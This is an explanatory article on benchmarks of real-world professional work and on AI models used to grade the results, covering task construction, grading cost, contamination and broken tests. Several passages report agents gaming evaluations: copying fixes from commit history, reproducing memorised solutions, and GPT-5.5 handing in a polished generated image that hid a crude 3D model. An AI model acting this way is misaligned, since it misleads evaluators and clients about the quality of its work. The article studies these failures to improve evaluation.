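# Benchmarks of open-ended real-world tasks and the use of AI models to grade the results

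## What open-ended tasks are and why their results are hard to grade

Benchmarks of open-ended work measure how well an AI system does a whole piece of professional work, such as a financial model, a floor plan or a research report. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, which lets people compare systems and track their progress. Most AI benchmarks consist of questions with known answers, so a short program can score them. Nobody can write an answer key for a floor plan, because many different plans would be good. Human experts or a second AI model must examine the result, and if a model does it, somebody has to check how far to trust its grades.

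### A furniture plan, from brief to deliverable

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collects 240 projects, most of which freelancers had already carried out for paying clients. Each project comes with a brief, usually a folder of input files, and the files that the professional produced. In one project, the client wanted a new bathroom design and a furniture plan for the whole flat. The input files are the floor plan from the official property register, a plan and photographs of the bathroom, and an image with extra measurements. The freelancer had to make three bathroom designs, with a wall-hung toilet in a spot that the client had marked, and six furniture layouts. The client also wanted a clean computer drawing of the old floor plan and, for one of the six layouts, lighting, electrical, floor-finish and toilet-installation plans.

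The *deliverable* is the file or set of files returned at the end of the task. An AI system that takes the freelancer's place is an *agent*, an AI model that works on a task over many steps with tools such as a file system, a browser or office software. The *scaffold* is the software around the model that provides these tools, along with instructions, memory and a budget. Mazeika and colleagues used one scaffold that gave the model a remote Linux desktop with mouse, keyboard and screenshots, and another that gave it a command line and separate tools for making images, speech and video.

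A program could check a fair part of what the client wants here, though seldom all of any one item:

| What the client wants | What a program can check | What someone has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Three bathroom designs, each with at least three rendered views of 1,200 pixels or more, one from above | Number, format and size of the images | Whether the views show the same room, and whether the client really gets three alternatives |
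| Six furniture layouts as PDF files, with key clearances in feet and inches | Six PDF files, with dimensions in the right units | Which clearances are the key ones, and whether anyone could live with the layout |
| A clean drawing of the old floor plan, to scale | Wall lengths against the known measurements, within a tolerance that somebody has to choose | Whether another draughtsman could work from it |
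| An electrical plan with outlets, switches, mounting heights and a legend | Presence of a legend, and a height beside each symbol | Whether the outlets are where the furniture needs them |

The right-hand column holds *unverifiable output*, which means results whose quality no program or answer key can settle. Someone has to judge them by looking at the work and understanding what it is for. Their quality is still not a matter of whim, since any tenant would notice an outlet behind a wardrobe.

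As the table suggests, a single task can combine requirements that a program can verify with others that require judgment. The brief for a web game in the same collection limits the total file size to 5 MB, which a program can check quickly, but also calls for a "satisfying sound effect" when an object drops. Another client wants a dashboard of happiness scores by country. A program can compare every number on the map with the client's spreadsheet, but whether the design fits "the theme of happiness" is a matter of judgment. Work often fails on the requirements that need judgment. The rejected deliverables that Mazeika and colleagues describe include web games that run but look amateurish, and houses whose appearance changes from one 3D view to the next.

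Benchmark designers can make results easier to grade by narrowing the task. In OpenAI's *Evaluating Grounded Spatial Reasoning with GPT-5.5*, the model has to write its furniture layout as a specification that gives every object's centre and dimensions in inches and one of four rotations. Geometry checks can then test the layout, and a picture of it is included only for people to look over. *Blueprint-Bench* (2025) gives the agent about 20 interior photographs of each of 50 apartments. The agent has to draw the floor plan, and a program scores the drawing by which rooms connect and how they rank by size. This score is easy to compute and repeatable. But a plan could have the right connections and order of sizes even if every wall were the wrong length, which would have led the freelancer's client to reject it.

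### Why exam-style benchmarks leave this work out

An exam-style benchmark such as MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions in dozens of subjects, depends on short, specific answers that a program can check. So it can only include questions that contain everything the model needs and have one right answer.

Professional work seldom takes the form of an exam. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that OpenAI built with experienced professionals from 44 occupations. About two thirds of its tasks come with at least one reference file, and some come with as many as 38. The results include slide decks, spreadsheets, drawings, audio and video as well as text. A typical task takes a professional hours, and a few take weeks. The experts who grade the results look at correctness, but also at structure, style, format, appearance and relevance, which exams don't grade.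 OpenAI's post announcing GDPval, *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), says that academic tests and coding contests pushed models to reason better, but often fall short of what people do in their everyday work.

So even a large rise in a model's exam score is little evidence of whether it can produce a usable floor plan. This is partly a matter of convenience, since the first benchmarks were the ones that a program could score.

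### What it costs to have experts grade

The obvious graders are people who do the work for a living. In GDPval they make *pairwise comparisons*, in which an expert in the occupation sees two unlabeled deliverables for the same task, one from a model and one from a professional, and either picks the better one or calls a tie. Patwardhan and colleagues report that each comparison took over an hour on average. They collected three deliverables per task from every model and had three experts grade each one, which makes nine comparisons per task and 1,980 across the 220 tasks they graded this way. At an hour each, that is nearly a full working year of expert time per model. An expert's first look at a task took 109 minutes on average, worth about $86 at the occupation's median wage, and Patwardhan and colleagues think that professionals as experienced as theirs would cost more on the market.

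The cost of grading also recurs, because results have to be graded again whenever the model, prompt or scaffold changes to find out whether the change helped.

Mazeika and colleagues needed much less time, an average of 11.4 minutes to compare an AI deliverable with the human one, with two or three evaluators per project to obtain a majority. Grading was this quick because much of the work was bad. In October 2025 the best agent in their test completed only 2.5% of the projects to an acceptable standard. Many deliverables had glaring faults, and evaluators were told to stop as soon as they found a critical one. Mazeika and colleagues expect grading to take longer as agents come closer to finishing the projects. Expert grading would then become more expensive just as the results become interesting, which is awkward for a benchmark. The AI deliverables themselves cost an average of only $2.34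 each to generate.

### From word overlap to model graders

Researchers tried to automate grading well before there were AI agents to test. BLEU, a 2002 metric for machine translation, and ROUGE, a 2004 metric for summaries, both count the words and word sequences that a text shares with a reference text. This works tolerably when good outputs resemble each other, but it fails for open questions, because a good answer may share few words with the reference and a wrong one may share nearly all of them. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) similarly criticise simple string matching for missing meaning and breaking when the format or phrasing changes.

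The alternative is a *model grader*, an AI model that scores another model's output. The literature also calls it an autograder or "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM for large language model). The second name comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* by Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), who considered their study of the method the first systematic one. They had the model either compare two answers or mark a single answer, with or without a reference solution. Later benchmarks often also give the grader a *rubric*, a list of criteria, often weighted, for checking the deliverable. For the flat, one criterion would be "The package contains six furniture layouts", and another would be "every layout leaves the door to the veranda free".

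MT-Bench, the test set in that study, has 80 questions, each with a follow-up. In one, the model writes a travel post about Hawaii and then rewrites it so that every sentence begins with the letter A. Six chatbots answered the questions, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared the answers in pairs. GPT-4 also compared them and agreed with the human judgments 85% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81% of the time. The often-repeated claim that a model grader reaches about 80% agreement, as good as a human, comes from this study.

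Both percentages count only the cases in which each side named a winner. They exclude ties and cases in which GPT-4 reversed its verdict when the two answers swapped places. With ties included and reversals counted as ties, agreement on the opening questions was 66% between GPT-4 and people and 63% among people, compared with 33% for guessing. GPT-4 still did as well as a second human, but this level of agreement seems much less reassuring. Agreement also depended on how different the chatbots were in quality, ranging from about 70% when they were close to nearly 100% when one was far better.

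Zheng and colleagues also found weaknesses in the judge. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 judgements on ten mathematics questions. It could solve such problems on their own, but the answers it was grading misled it. When it first solved each problem separately and then graded with its solution in view, the failures fell to 3 of 20. The two other models they tested as judges nearly always preferred an answer padded with a restatement of its own list, but GPT-4 seldom did.

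### Why the 80% does not carry over

Today's models are far stronger than the GPT-4 of 2023, so the old figure is a poor guide to how well they would grade a chat answer. It is an even poorer guide to how well they would grade the flat, more because of the task than the model.

When GPT-4 graded chat answers, it received both answers in full as text. A grader of deliverables must first open the drawing, recalculate the spreadsheet, play the game or listen to the recording. The experimental grader that OpenAI built for GDPval in 2025 had no internet access and could run only Python. It lacked some of the fonts in the professionals' files, so certain pages rendered differently than they would on an ordinary computer, and it had trouble with sounds other than speech. Patwardhan and colleagues marked 12 of the 220 tasks as ungradable for such reasons, and OpenAI said at the time that the grader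 was not reliable enough to replace experts. Mazeika and colleagues decided against using a model grader that same year. Better tools can remove these limits, which are specific to particular software in 2025. Even so, an agreement rate for chat answers does not show whether a grader has opened all the files.

The two tasks also require different kinds of judgment. A reader of two travel posts reports a preference, and can do so after one reading. The client with the flat has to decide whether a contractor can build from the plans, and one wrong dimension may make that impossible even if everything else looks good. Finding the error takes trade knowledge and patience, and is presumably what the experts spend their hour on. A grader that is good at predicting which text people like may well miss it.

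Graders agree less often when two answers are close in quality. MT-Bench compared GPT-4 with models as weak as LLaMA-13B, an early open model not trained for chat, and these easy pairs raise the average rate of agreement. Comparisons between two current agents, or between an agent and a professional, include more hard pairs.

### Questions to put to a score

To interpret an agent's score of 60% on such a benchmark, a reader first needs to know whether the tasks resemble real work. The client's brief for the flat is long and exact, but many real clients give shorter or vaguer ones. OpenAI points out that GDPval gives the model a single attempt, whereas a lawyer may revise a legal brief after the client comments on it, or may have to talk to the client before either knows that the case requires a legal brief.

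Readers also need to know whether the grader is right. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan et al., 2026) lists several known faults of model graders, including verdicts that change with the wording of the instructions and a preference for long answers or for the grader's own style. Even an accurate rate of agreement with human graders can mislead, because a grader can agree often without examining the work. The best agent in the Remote Labor Index succeeded on 2.5% of projects, so a grader that rejected everything without opening a file would have matched the human verdict on 97.5% of that agent's projects.

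Even when a grader applies every criterion correctly, an agent may be able to get a high score without doing the job the criteria are meant to measure. This problem is called *surface compliance*. Mazeika and colleagues first wrote detailed rubrics for each project but abandoned them because a deliverable could satisfy the rubric and still fall below professional standards, especially in design. For example, six PDF files that show the same furniture layout, with the sofa turned a little further each time, would pass a check for six layouts that only counts files.

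## Building the tasks and running the model on them

Professionals have also done the tasks in GDPval and the Remote Labor Index (RLI), but the two teams collected the tasks differently. For GDPval, OpenAI's team used statistics about the US economy to choose occupations, then had experts write tasks for them. The RLI team bought projects that freelancers had already finished and discarded the ones that would not work as test items.

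### From GDP statistics to 1,320 tasks

Patwardhan and colleagues began with the nine sectors that each produce more than 5% of US GDP. From each sector they took the occupations done mostly on a computer that had the highest total wages, usually five. To identify these occupations, they had GPT-4o label every task listed for each occupation in a US Department of Labor database as digital or not. An occupation qualified if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, with more weight on tasks that are frequent, important and relevant to the job. This gave 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and concierges, whose workers together earn $3 trillion a year.

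The task writers had at least four years of experience in their occupation and averaged 14. They had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz, and fewer than one in ten applicants contributed to the full set. Each expert wrote a request based on real work, attached any files needed and supplied a deliverable. Patwardhan and colleagues show one task on a conference poster. In it, the model has to act as a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii and make a PDF guide to booking stays on the property. The expert attached one document with the booking steps and another with screenshots, and explained who would use the guide.

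Every task then went through review. An OpenAI model flagged submissions that had no files attached, did not fit the occupation or seemed to need only five minutes of work, but the experts could ignore its advice. A general reviewer checked the basic requirements. A reviewer from the occupation judged whether the task was typical and whether a colleague could complete it with the material provided. Another expert then worked with the task's author until the task was good enough. Tasks received five human reviews on average and never fewer than three. The experts who later graded deliverables rated 89% of the tasks as well specified and about 8% as underspecified.

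Most reviewers had also written tasks for the benchmark. They knew the field, but they may have shared the task writers' unstated assumptions, so an outsider might find more gaps.

GDPval includes many occupations but covers only a little of the work in each. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 per occupation, and OpenAI released 220 of them, five per occupation. The released tasks cover 208 of the 1,470 occupational tasks that Patwardhan and colleagues counted in the database, about 14%.

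### From 550 freelance projects to 240

Mazeika and colleagues started with the 64 job categories of Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work. They dropped categories that require physical labour, a team or contact with the client. They also dropped work whose results take time to appear, such as search-engine optimisation, and work that a web-based viewer can't display. They then posted a job advertisement for each of the 43 remaining categories and recruited 358 freelancers, who had worked an average of more than 2,300 hours on the platform. The freelancers sold them 550 past projects for between $15 and $200 each, with an average of $41. About 40 more projects came from commissions and from work the team found online and used with the author's permission.

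The team then checked whether each brief and its input files contained everything needed to do the job, and asked the freelancer for whatever was missing. They blurred clients' faces and replaced company names and logos with invented ones. They also divided every brief into the same three parts: the work, the material provided and the deliverables, while trying to keep the client's wording. Finally, they confirmed that a reasonable client would accept the freelancer's deliverable, because graders would later use it as the standard.

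This left 240 projects in 23 categories. They took the professionals an average of 28.9 hours (median 11.5) and cost an average of $633 (median $200). The average time is close to that of a random sample of Upwork jobs. The freelancers reported these figures themselves, and times are available for only 84% of the projects. GDPval's tasks are smaller, with an average of seven hours according to Patwardhan and colleagues, although a table in their appendix gives an average of 8.6 hours and a median of four for the full set.

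Mazeika and colleagues left out content writing and related categories because AI systems could already do many of those projects. An agent's automation rate, the share of projects on which its work is at least as good as the professional's, therefore probably understates how much of Upwork's writing-heavy market it could handle. But they also left out tutoring, project management and other work that depends on dealing with people, where agents might do worse, and nobody has measured which exclusion affects the rate more.

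In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a comparison for the research organisation Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) consider RLI the more realistic of the two because real clients ordered most of the projects. They also wonder whether $41 is enough to buy representative work. An advantage of the low price is that hardly anyone created these projects with a benchmark in mind. However, the freelancers chose which projects to sell, and $41 gave them little reason to look for their most complicated one.

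### One occupation or many

GDPval has five public tasks per occupation, so each task accounts for 20% of an occupation's score. The average over all 44 occupations is much steadier, but five tasks are too few to show that one model is better than another at accounting. APEX-Agents, a benchmark from the company Mercor, has 480 tasks from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. This allows firmer conclusions about those professions, but none about other occupations such as nursing.

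In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) of the research firm SemiAnalysis reject sampling by share of GDP. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few sectors where very capable models pay off most. Their benchmark covers eleven domains, including chip design, finance, law, biology, cybersecurity and AI research itself, and deliberately omits government, real estate and insurance. If their forecast is right, the benchmark is a sensible way to choose between leading models. It can't measure how much ordinary office work AI can do, which is closer to GDPval's purpose.

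Selecting tasks for difficulty also changes what a low score means. Kan and colleagues describe the expertise needed to make tasks that the best models solve less than 20% of the time. APEX-Agents used language models to help make its tasks harder, and Brand and Burnham say it is unclear how far this took them from normal work. A model that fails nine in ten tasks selected for difficulty would not necessarily fail nine in ten assignments at a bank.

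### Context in the prompt or in the files

GDPval and RLI both give the model the information it needs in the prompt and a few files. This is fair, because a missing fact can't cause a failure, and it gives graders a clear statement of what the client wanted. But it removes the work of finding out what to do and where the information is, which is a large part of many jobs.

To test how much this matters, Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their original length on average by removing details such as where to find data in the reference files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. Human experts graded GPT-5's deliverables, and it did worse with the shorter prompts. They used an earlier version of the public task set, so the win rates can't be compared with the main results.

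The experiment mixes the difficulty of finding information with the difficulty of not knowing unstated preferences. A good worker can find a number in a spreadsheet without being told where it is, but even an experienced professional has to ask about an unstated format preference to know it. GPT-5 could not ask, and RLI's standard prompt tells the agent not to ask questions. Some of the loss may therefore come from having no client to consult, and a model would get no credit in either benchmark for asking good questions.

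Another approach is to put the context in files and let the agent search for it. APEX-Agents gives the agent a file system with duplicates and half-finished projects for other clients. In GDPx, every task takes place in a simulated workplace. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* describes a finance case in which a fund buys about 62% of a snack company for $880 million. The agent has to find the relevant facts in about 2,000 files, as a junior associate would. AA-Briefcase, a benchmark from the analytics firm Artificial Analysis, builds multi-week projects from thousands of chat threads, emails, meeting transcripts and data exports.

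These designs expose errors that would not show up if the prompt contained everything the model needed. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that weaker models in AA-Briefcase miss relevant files or produce unusable results, while stronger ones meet the obvious requirements but overlook details that emerge only when several sources are read together.

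But a simulated workplace is harder to build and check. Someone has to write thousands of files that are consistent except where they're meant to conflict. If an old budget contradicts the new one by accident, a careful agent may give a reasonable answer that gets marked wrong. The mess is also artificial, and Brand and Burnham say they can't judge how closely the mess in APEX-Agents resembles that of a real office. They find RLI's tidy folders fairly realistic for freelance work, since a freelancer usually starts with little background.

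### Public or private tasks

Mazeika and colleagues published ten of their projects and kept 230 private. GDPval has 220 public tasks and 1,100 private ones, and APEX-Agents is entirely public. Publishing the tasks lets other people run the benchmark, look for faults and see what a score is based on. But it also makes the tasks or their solutions more likely to end up in a model's training data. The model can then reproduce a solution from memory, a problem known as *contamination*.

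Private tasks are safer in this respect, but outsiders have to trust the people who hold them. Brand and Burnham had only ten projects to look at when they judged RLI. Outsiders can't easily check the scoring either. Scale AI's official results page, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, says that all leaderboard scores come from the 230 private projects. But published rates of 6.25% and 8.33% correspond to 15 and 20 projects out of 240, and to no whole number out of 230, so the ten public projects seem to count as well. If they do, a model trained on them could gain up to four percentage points, more than the best agent's entire score in 2025.

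Keeping a task secret does not help if a solution is already online. Mazeika and colleagues say that none of their project descriptions can be found by searching, and they block the websites where some of the freelancers' work appears, but Brand and Burnham point out that an archive or another site may carry the same work. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* reports that 14 start-ups that sell training data to AI companies prepared the tasks for GDPx, so models may have trained on similar exercises from the same start-ups even if they have never seen the test itself.

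Tasks that require the web also become outdated. Brand and Burnham estimate that more than half of GDPval's tasks involve research, and they found two with links that no longer worked. About 5% of the tasks assume a date that has since passed. One requires an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, written as if that period had not yet ended, which is easier for a model that can look up what happened.

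### Finding broken tasks

Some tasks can't be completed as written, or are graded in a way that rejects good work. The best-documented cases come from SWE-bench, a family of coding benchmarks taken from real software projects. The agent receives a project's code and a description of a problem, and has to change the code to fix it. Hidden tests, which are small programs, then check whether the change works. Grading should be easy, since no one has to judge the agent's work.

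In February 2026, OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, which the major AI companies had been using to compare their models. OpenAI examined only the problems that its best model could not solve consistently, and 59.4% of them had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions, according to the newsletter essay *BYOB*. These were the problems that still separated the leading models, so the faulty tests distorted comparisons more than faulty tests on easier problems would have.

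The audit also found contamination. When OpenAI gave GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash only a task's identification number and a brief hint, each could reproduce the original fix. The models also supplied variable names and comments that appear nowhere in the problem description.

OpenAI recommended a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro, and withdrew that recommendation a few months later. In the second audit, described in The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, an automated screen flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents examined each flagged task, and a human researcher made the final decision, classifying 200 as broken, or 27.4% of the 731. Five experienced software developers separately reviewed the same 286 tasks and rejected 249, or 34.1% of the 731. The two reviews agreed in 74% of cases. Both covered only the flagged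 tasks, so they would have missed any broken tasks among the other 445.

The audit found four kinds of fault:

- tests so strict that they reject solutions that work
- requirements that appear only in the hidden tests
- tests so shallow that incomplete solutions pass
- descriptions that point in the wrong direction.

In one task, the description specified a single space but the hidden test required two, so an agent that followed the instructions would fail.

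Broken tasks can raise scores as well as lower them. The top score on SWE-bench Pro had reached 80.3%, or about 587 tasks, but only 531 tasks were sound by the more lenient count, so the top model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Shallow tests may explain some of these passes, and copying may explain others. Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark in June after finding that some models took the solution from the project's *commit history*, the record of all past changes to the code.

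An audit that starts with the tasks models fail, as the first one did, will find tests that are too strict and miss those that are too lenient. Correcting only what it finds can therefore raise scores but not lower them. A fair audit also needs a sample of the tasks that models pass.

According to OpenAI, part of the trouble is that the original programmers wrote their tests to check one particular change, and such tests often reject other good solutions. RLI could have a similar problem, because each freelancer's deliverable is only one way to do the job. For fewer than 20 projects, Mazeika and colleagues show graders a note, for example that the agent doesn't need to supply features the freelancer added beyond the brief.

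A human deliverable shows that the job is possible but not that the brief is sufficient, since the freelancer may have learned something from the client in a message that nobody saved. The most direct check is to have a second professional, new to the project, do the job from the brief and files alone. This is expensive for a 29-hour job. GDPval's occupational reviewers only had to judge whether a colleague could do the task, which is much cheaper but will miss some problems that appear halfway through.

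Models can help with the review, especially as tasks become harder. In ChinaTalk's *AI Evals for the Situation Room, Explained*, Florian Brand, who co-wrote the Epoch AI comparison, says that the experts who write the hardest questions are sometimes slightly wrong. ChinaTalk's introduction says that models now catch their mistakes. Both GDPval and the SWE-bench Pro audit used models to help with the review and left the decision to a person. Leaving it to a person seems right, given that the developers in the Pro audit rejected 49 more tasks than the agents and the researcher did.

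### Tools, time and money

Once the tasks are ready, somebody has to decide what the agent may use and for how long. RLI shows how much these decisions can change within a year. The table compares the arrangements in the original paper with those in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* of July 2026:

| | At launch, October 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
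| Scaffold | A command line, a Linux desktop, or a finished product such as Manus | Claude Code for Anthropic's models and Codex for OpenAI's, both with control of mouse and screen |
| Software | Standard tools, plus separate models for images, speech and video in the command-line version | More than 30 professional applications, including Blender, FreeCAD and GIMP |
| Time per project | One hour by default on the desktop | Up to 24 hours |
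| Spending limit per project | $30 | $50, or $150 for Claude Fable 5 |
| Check before handing in | Instructions to inspect its own files, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 only | A second agent acts as a critic |

Brand and Burnham suspected that the launch conditions had understated what the models could do. An hour is short for a job that takes a person several days, and the desktop came with little relevant software. Photoshop and Fusion 360, a program for designing physical parts, don't run on Linux, so agents had to use weaker substitutes. In the command-line version, the agent could call Veo 3, Google's video model. Videos made with Veo had its faults, such as garbled on-screen text, and graders counted these against the agent.

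The money was probably not what held the agents back, since no model reached the $30 limit.

Mazeika and colleagues compared two scaffolds directly. GPT-5 completed 1.7% of the projects with the command line and 0.8% with the desktop. That is four projects against two, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They interpret the result as a sign that models could not yet make full use of a desktop.

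The best automation rate rose from 2.5% to 15.8% between the two set-ups, but both the models and the conditions changed, so the rise can't be attributed entirely to better models. Some evidence suggests that the conditions alone didn't cause the rise either. The RLI team told Brand and Burnham that a longer time limit and more software were already in place when Claude Opus 4.5 was tested, and it still scored only about 4%. Separating the causes would require running an old model in the new set-up or a new model in the old one.

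Claude Fable 5 costs more per token, the unit of text in which AI companies charge, so the Center for AI Safety gave it three times the other models' budget to let most of its projects finish. An equal budget might have been unfair because it would have cut off the more expensive model more often, but a company with $50 to spend on a project would want to know what each model can do for $50. At these limits, one pass through all 240 projects costs up to $12,000, or $36,000 for Fable 5, not including grading.

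Costs also vary a great deal between models with similar results, so a score reported without the cost can make an expensive model look like the obvious choice. Tamindir reports that in GDPx, where tasks have a default limit of eight hours, Claude Opus 5.5 cost an average of $51.41 per task and Gemini 4 Carbon $16.29, although their scores differed by only 1.1 percentage points. The Decoder reports a range of about $0.04 to over $31 per task in AA-Briefcase.

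The set-up also includes the safety filters that come with many models, which are classifiers that block requests in dangerous fields. Kan and colleagues say that the filters lowered the GDPx scores of Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra in cybersecurity, biology and alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. Without these three domains, GPT-6 Astra moves from third place to first, according to Tamindir. Both rankings are useful, since the full one is closer to what a customer gets and the reduced one is closer to what the model can do.

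### What a better prompt changes

Patwardhan and colleagues noticed that GPT-5 often lost to the professionals because of obvious formatting errors, so they wrote a long prompt with a checking routine. The model had to convert every page and slide to an image, look at each one for cut-off or overlapping text, and run a program to find blank pages. It then had to compare its files with the instructions and reopen each one before submitting them. If it found an error, it had to correct it and restart the routine.

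Although the prompt contained no hints for particular tasks, the share of runs in which the model looked at its own work rose from 15% to 97%. Black squares, which had appeared in more than half of its PDF files, disappeared. The share of PowerPoint files with gross formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and the win rate against professionals rose by five percentage points.

The model inspected its work in nearly every run, yet almost two thirds of its slide decks still had gross errors that it either did not notice or could not fix.

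It is unclear how much of the five-point gain came from the prompt's wording alone, because the same round of improvements also let the agent download files from the web and had a GPT-5 judge choose the best of four deliverables. The paper credits the prompt, but the conference poster attributes the gain more generally to reasoning, prompting and scaffolding. In a separate test, GPT-5 and an older model, o3, did better when they were allowed more reasoning before they answered.

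A five-point difference is enough to reorder models with similar scores. If a company tunes the prompt for its own model and runs its competitors' models with a standard one, the comparison will favour its own. Using one prompt for every model does not fully solve the problem, because a prompt written to fix GPT-5's black squares may be useless for a model that never produced any. In 2026, RLI runs each model in the best scaffold its maker offers, with few modifications. This tests each model near its best, but the conditions are not identical.

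RLI also moved the checking to a separate agent, because the Center for AI Safety found that agents are too optimistic about their own work. This critic opens the files, takes screenshots and compares the result with the brief as a demanding client would. The first agent then revises its work until the critic is satisfied or the money runs out. The center says this improves results and makes extra budget more useful, but it gives no figures comparing runs with and without the critic.

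A critic can't catch problems in work it is unable to inspect. In the July test, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator, although its actual 3D model was crude and had no surface textures. To notice this, the critic would have to open the 3D file and look at the geometry, which requires some of the skills the first agent lacked.

### How many attempts

The same model can produce a good floor plan on one attempt and a corrupt file on the next, so a single run per task gives a noisy score. GDPx and GDPval therefore use three attempts per task, and Under30CEO reports "pass@1", the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The extra attempts make the estimate more precise without making the task easier.

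Choosing the best of several attempts can raise a model's score. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, at least one of *n* attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a model that succeeds 30% of the time, four attempts bring this to 76%. The real gain is usually smaller, since a model tends to fail repeatedly on the same tasks and the judge may choose the wrong deliverable. Even so, a report that lists best-of-four scores beside single-attempt scores should always label which is which.

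In practice, somebody has to pay for the choosing. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated how much time GPT-5 would save if an expert reviewed its work and redid the task whenever it was not good enough. With *M* for the model's time, *R* for the expert's review, *H* for doing the task by hand and *w* for the model's win rate, one attempt takes on average

*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*) × *H*.

On the public tasks, an expert took 404 minutes to do the work (*H*) and 109 minutes to review the model's version (*R*). GPT-5 needed only four or five minutes, about a ninetieth of the expert's time, but it won just 39% of the time. Letting the model try once, then reviewing its work and fixing it if necessary, therefore takes about 360 minutes, which is 1.12 times as fast as working without AI. If the expert keeps trying until a deliverable is good enough, the speedup rises to 1.39 times. Patwardhan and colleagues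 consider this a low estimate, because people write better prompts and review faster after the first attempt. But they did not account for the consequences of catastrophic mistakes.

### What to record

A second team can repeat a run only if the first has written down how it was done. At a minimum, they need:

- the exact version of the tasks
- the model's version, its reasoning setting, the date, and whether the team used the developer interface or the consumer app
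- the scaffold and every prompt, including those that only one model received
- the installed software with version numbers, and any other AI models the agent could call
- internet access and blocked websites
- the limits on time and money, and how many tasks reached them
- the number of attempts, and who or what chose between them
- refusals by safety filters, and how they counted.

Published records of how models were run are often incomplete. Patwardhan and colleagues list more than a hundred software packages with version numbers, but they print their long prompt with some details of the scaffold removed. They ran Claude through its ordinary web app so that it could use a new file-creation feature. This was a fair way to show what Claude could do at the time, but Anthropic can change the app at any moment, and nobody else can restore the old version. Brand and Burnham found no description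 of how the Gemini and Grok models were run.

Mazeika and colleagues produced most of the Manus deliverables in June 2025 and some in September. Manus is an online product and may have changed in between, so its results may not all come from the same version.

The number of tasks that reached a limit is easy to collect but seldom published. An agent that reached its limit after an hour with half a floor plan failed for a different reason than one that handed in a bad plan after ten minutes. More time might help the first agent but probably not the second. The RLI team's desktop scaffold saved a log of every action, which is enough to distinguish the two kinds of failure.

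The deliverables are also worth keeping. Even with a perfect record, another run will produce different files, and the original model may no longer be available. Saved files let a new group of experts, or a new model grader, judge the same work.

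## Choosing how a result becomes a score

Benchmarks mostly turn an agent's work into a score in four ways. A program can check the final state of the agent's files or databases. A grader can compare two deliverables and pick the better one, check a deliverable against a rubric, or decide whether a client would accept it. The same deliverable can score well by one method and badly by another, because each method measures something different.

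### Checking the end state with a program

Some office work ends in changed records rather than a document. In AutomationBench, a benchmark from the software company Zapier, the agent works in simulated versions of Gmail, Salesforce, Slack and other business apps. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes how the firm scores 657 of these tasks. After the agent finishes, a program checks what the apps contain, and any method that produces the right result counts.

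Each check is either an objective or a guardrail. An objective is something the agent has to make true, such as a new delivery date in a customer's record. A guardrail is something that is true at the start and has to stay true, for example that no other customer's record has changed. An agent that breaks a guardrail gets zero for the task. Otherwise, it gets the percentage of objectives it completed. Guardrails sensibly earn no credit, since an agent that did nothing would satisfy all of them.

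This method costs little to run and always gives identical results the same score. But the designers have to list in advance everything a correct result contains and everything the agent must leave alone. The agent loses no points for damaging something they didn't list.

### Comparing two deliverables

GDPval uses pairwise comparisons by experts, with three attempts per task and three graders per attempt. Patwardhan and colleagues give the experts the request, the reference files and two or more unlabeled deliverables, and the experts explain their ranking in writing. Because three experts grade the same deliverable, comparing their verdicts also shows how much a result depends on the grader.

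The grading may not have been fully blind, however. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the filenames but didn't change style or content, and they warn that experts may have been able to tell which model had produced a deliverable. OpenAI's models used many em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok. An expert who recognises a model's work may grade it on the model's reputation instead of its quality. Benchmark designers could measure how often experts recognise a model's work by asking them after each verdict which deliverable they think came from a model.

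A comparison combines everything the expert cares about into one preference. In GDPval, Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on appearance and GPT-5 on accuracy, and Claude scored higher overall. A buyer who cares mainly about correct calculations might have ranked GPT-5 higher. Brand and Burnham also say they don't know what OpenAI did to make experts judge as paying customers would, rather than by superficial features.

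Ties complicate the win rate. With *W* wins and *T* ties in *N* comparisons, there are three ways to calculate it:

- wins only: *W* / *N*
- ties count half: (*W* + *T*/2) / *N*
- wins and ties: (*W* + *T*) / *N*

The choice matters for two models whose GDPval results Brand and Burnham quote:

| | Wins | Ties | Wins only | Ties count half | Wins and ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 60% | 14% | 60% | 67% | 74% |
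| GPT-5.2 | 50% | 21% | 50% | 60.5% | 71% |

GPT-5.2 Pro leads by ten points if only wins count, but by three if ties count as wins. Brand and Burnham prefer to count ties as well as wins, because some of the professionals' deliverables may leave so little room for improvement that even an excellent model could only tie. But this also raises the model's score when hurried graders see no difference between two deliverables.

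### From comparisons to Elo ratings

If nearly every agent loses to the professional, comparing each agent with the professional reveals little about which agent is better. Designers can then compare the agents with each other and convert the results into *Elo ratings*, which come from chess. If agent A has rating *Ra* and agent B has rating *Rb*, the expected score of A against B is

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*Rb* − *Ra*)/400)).

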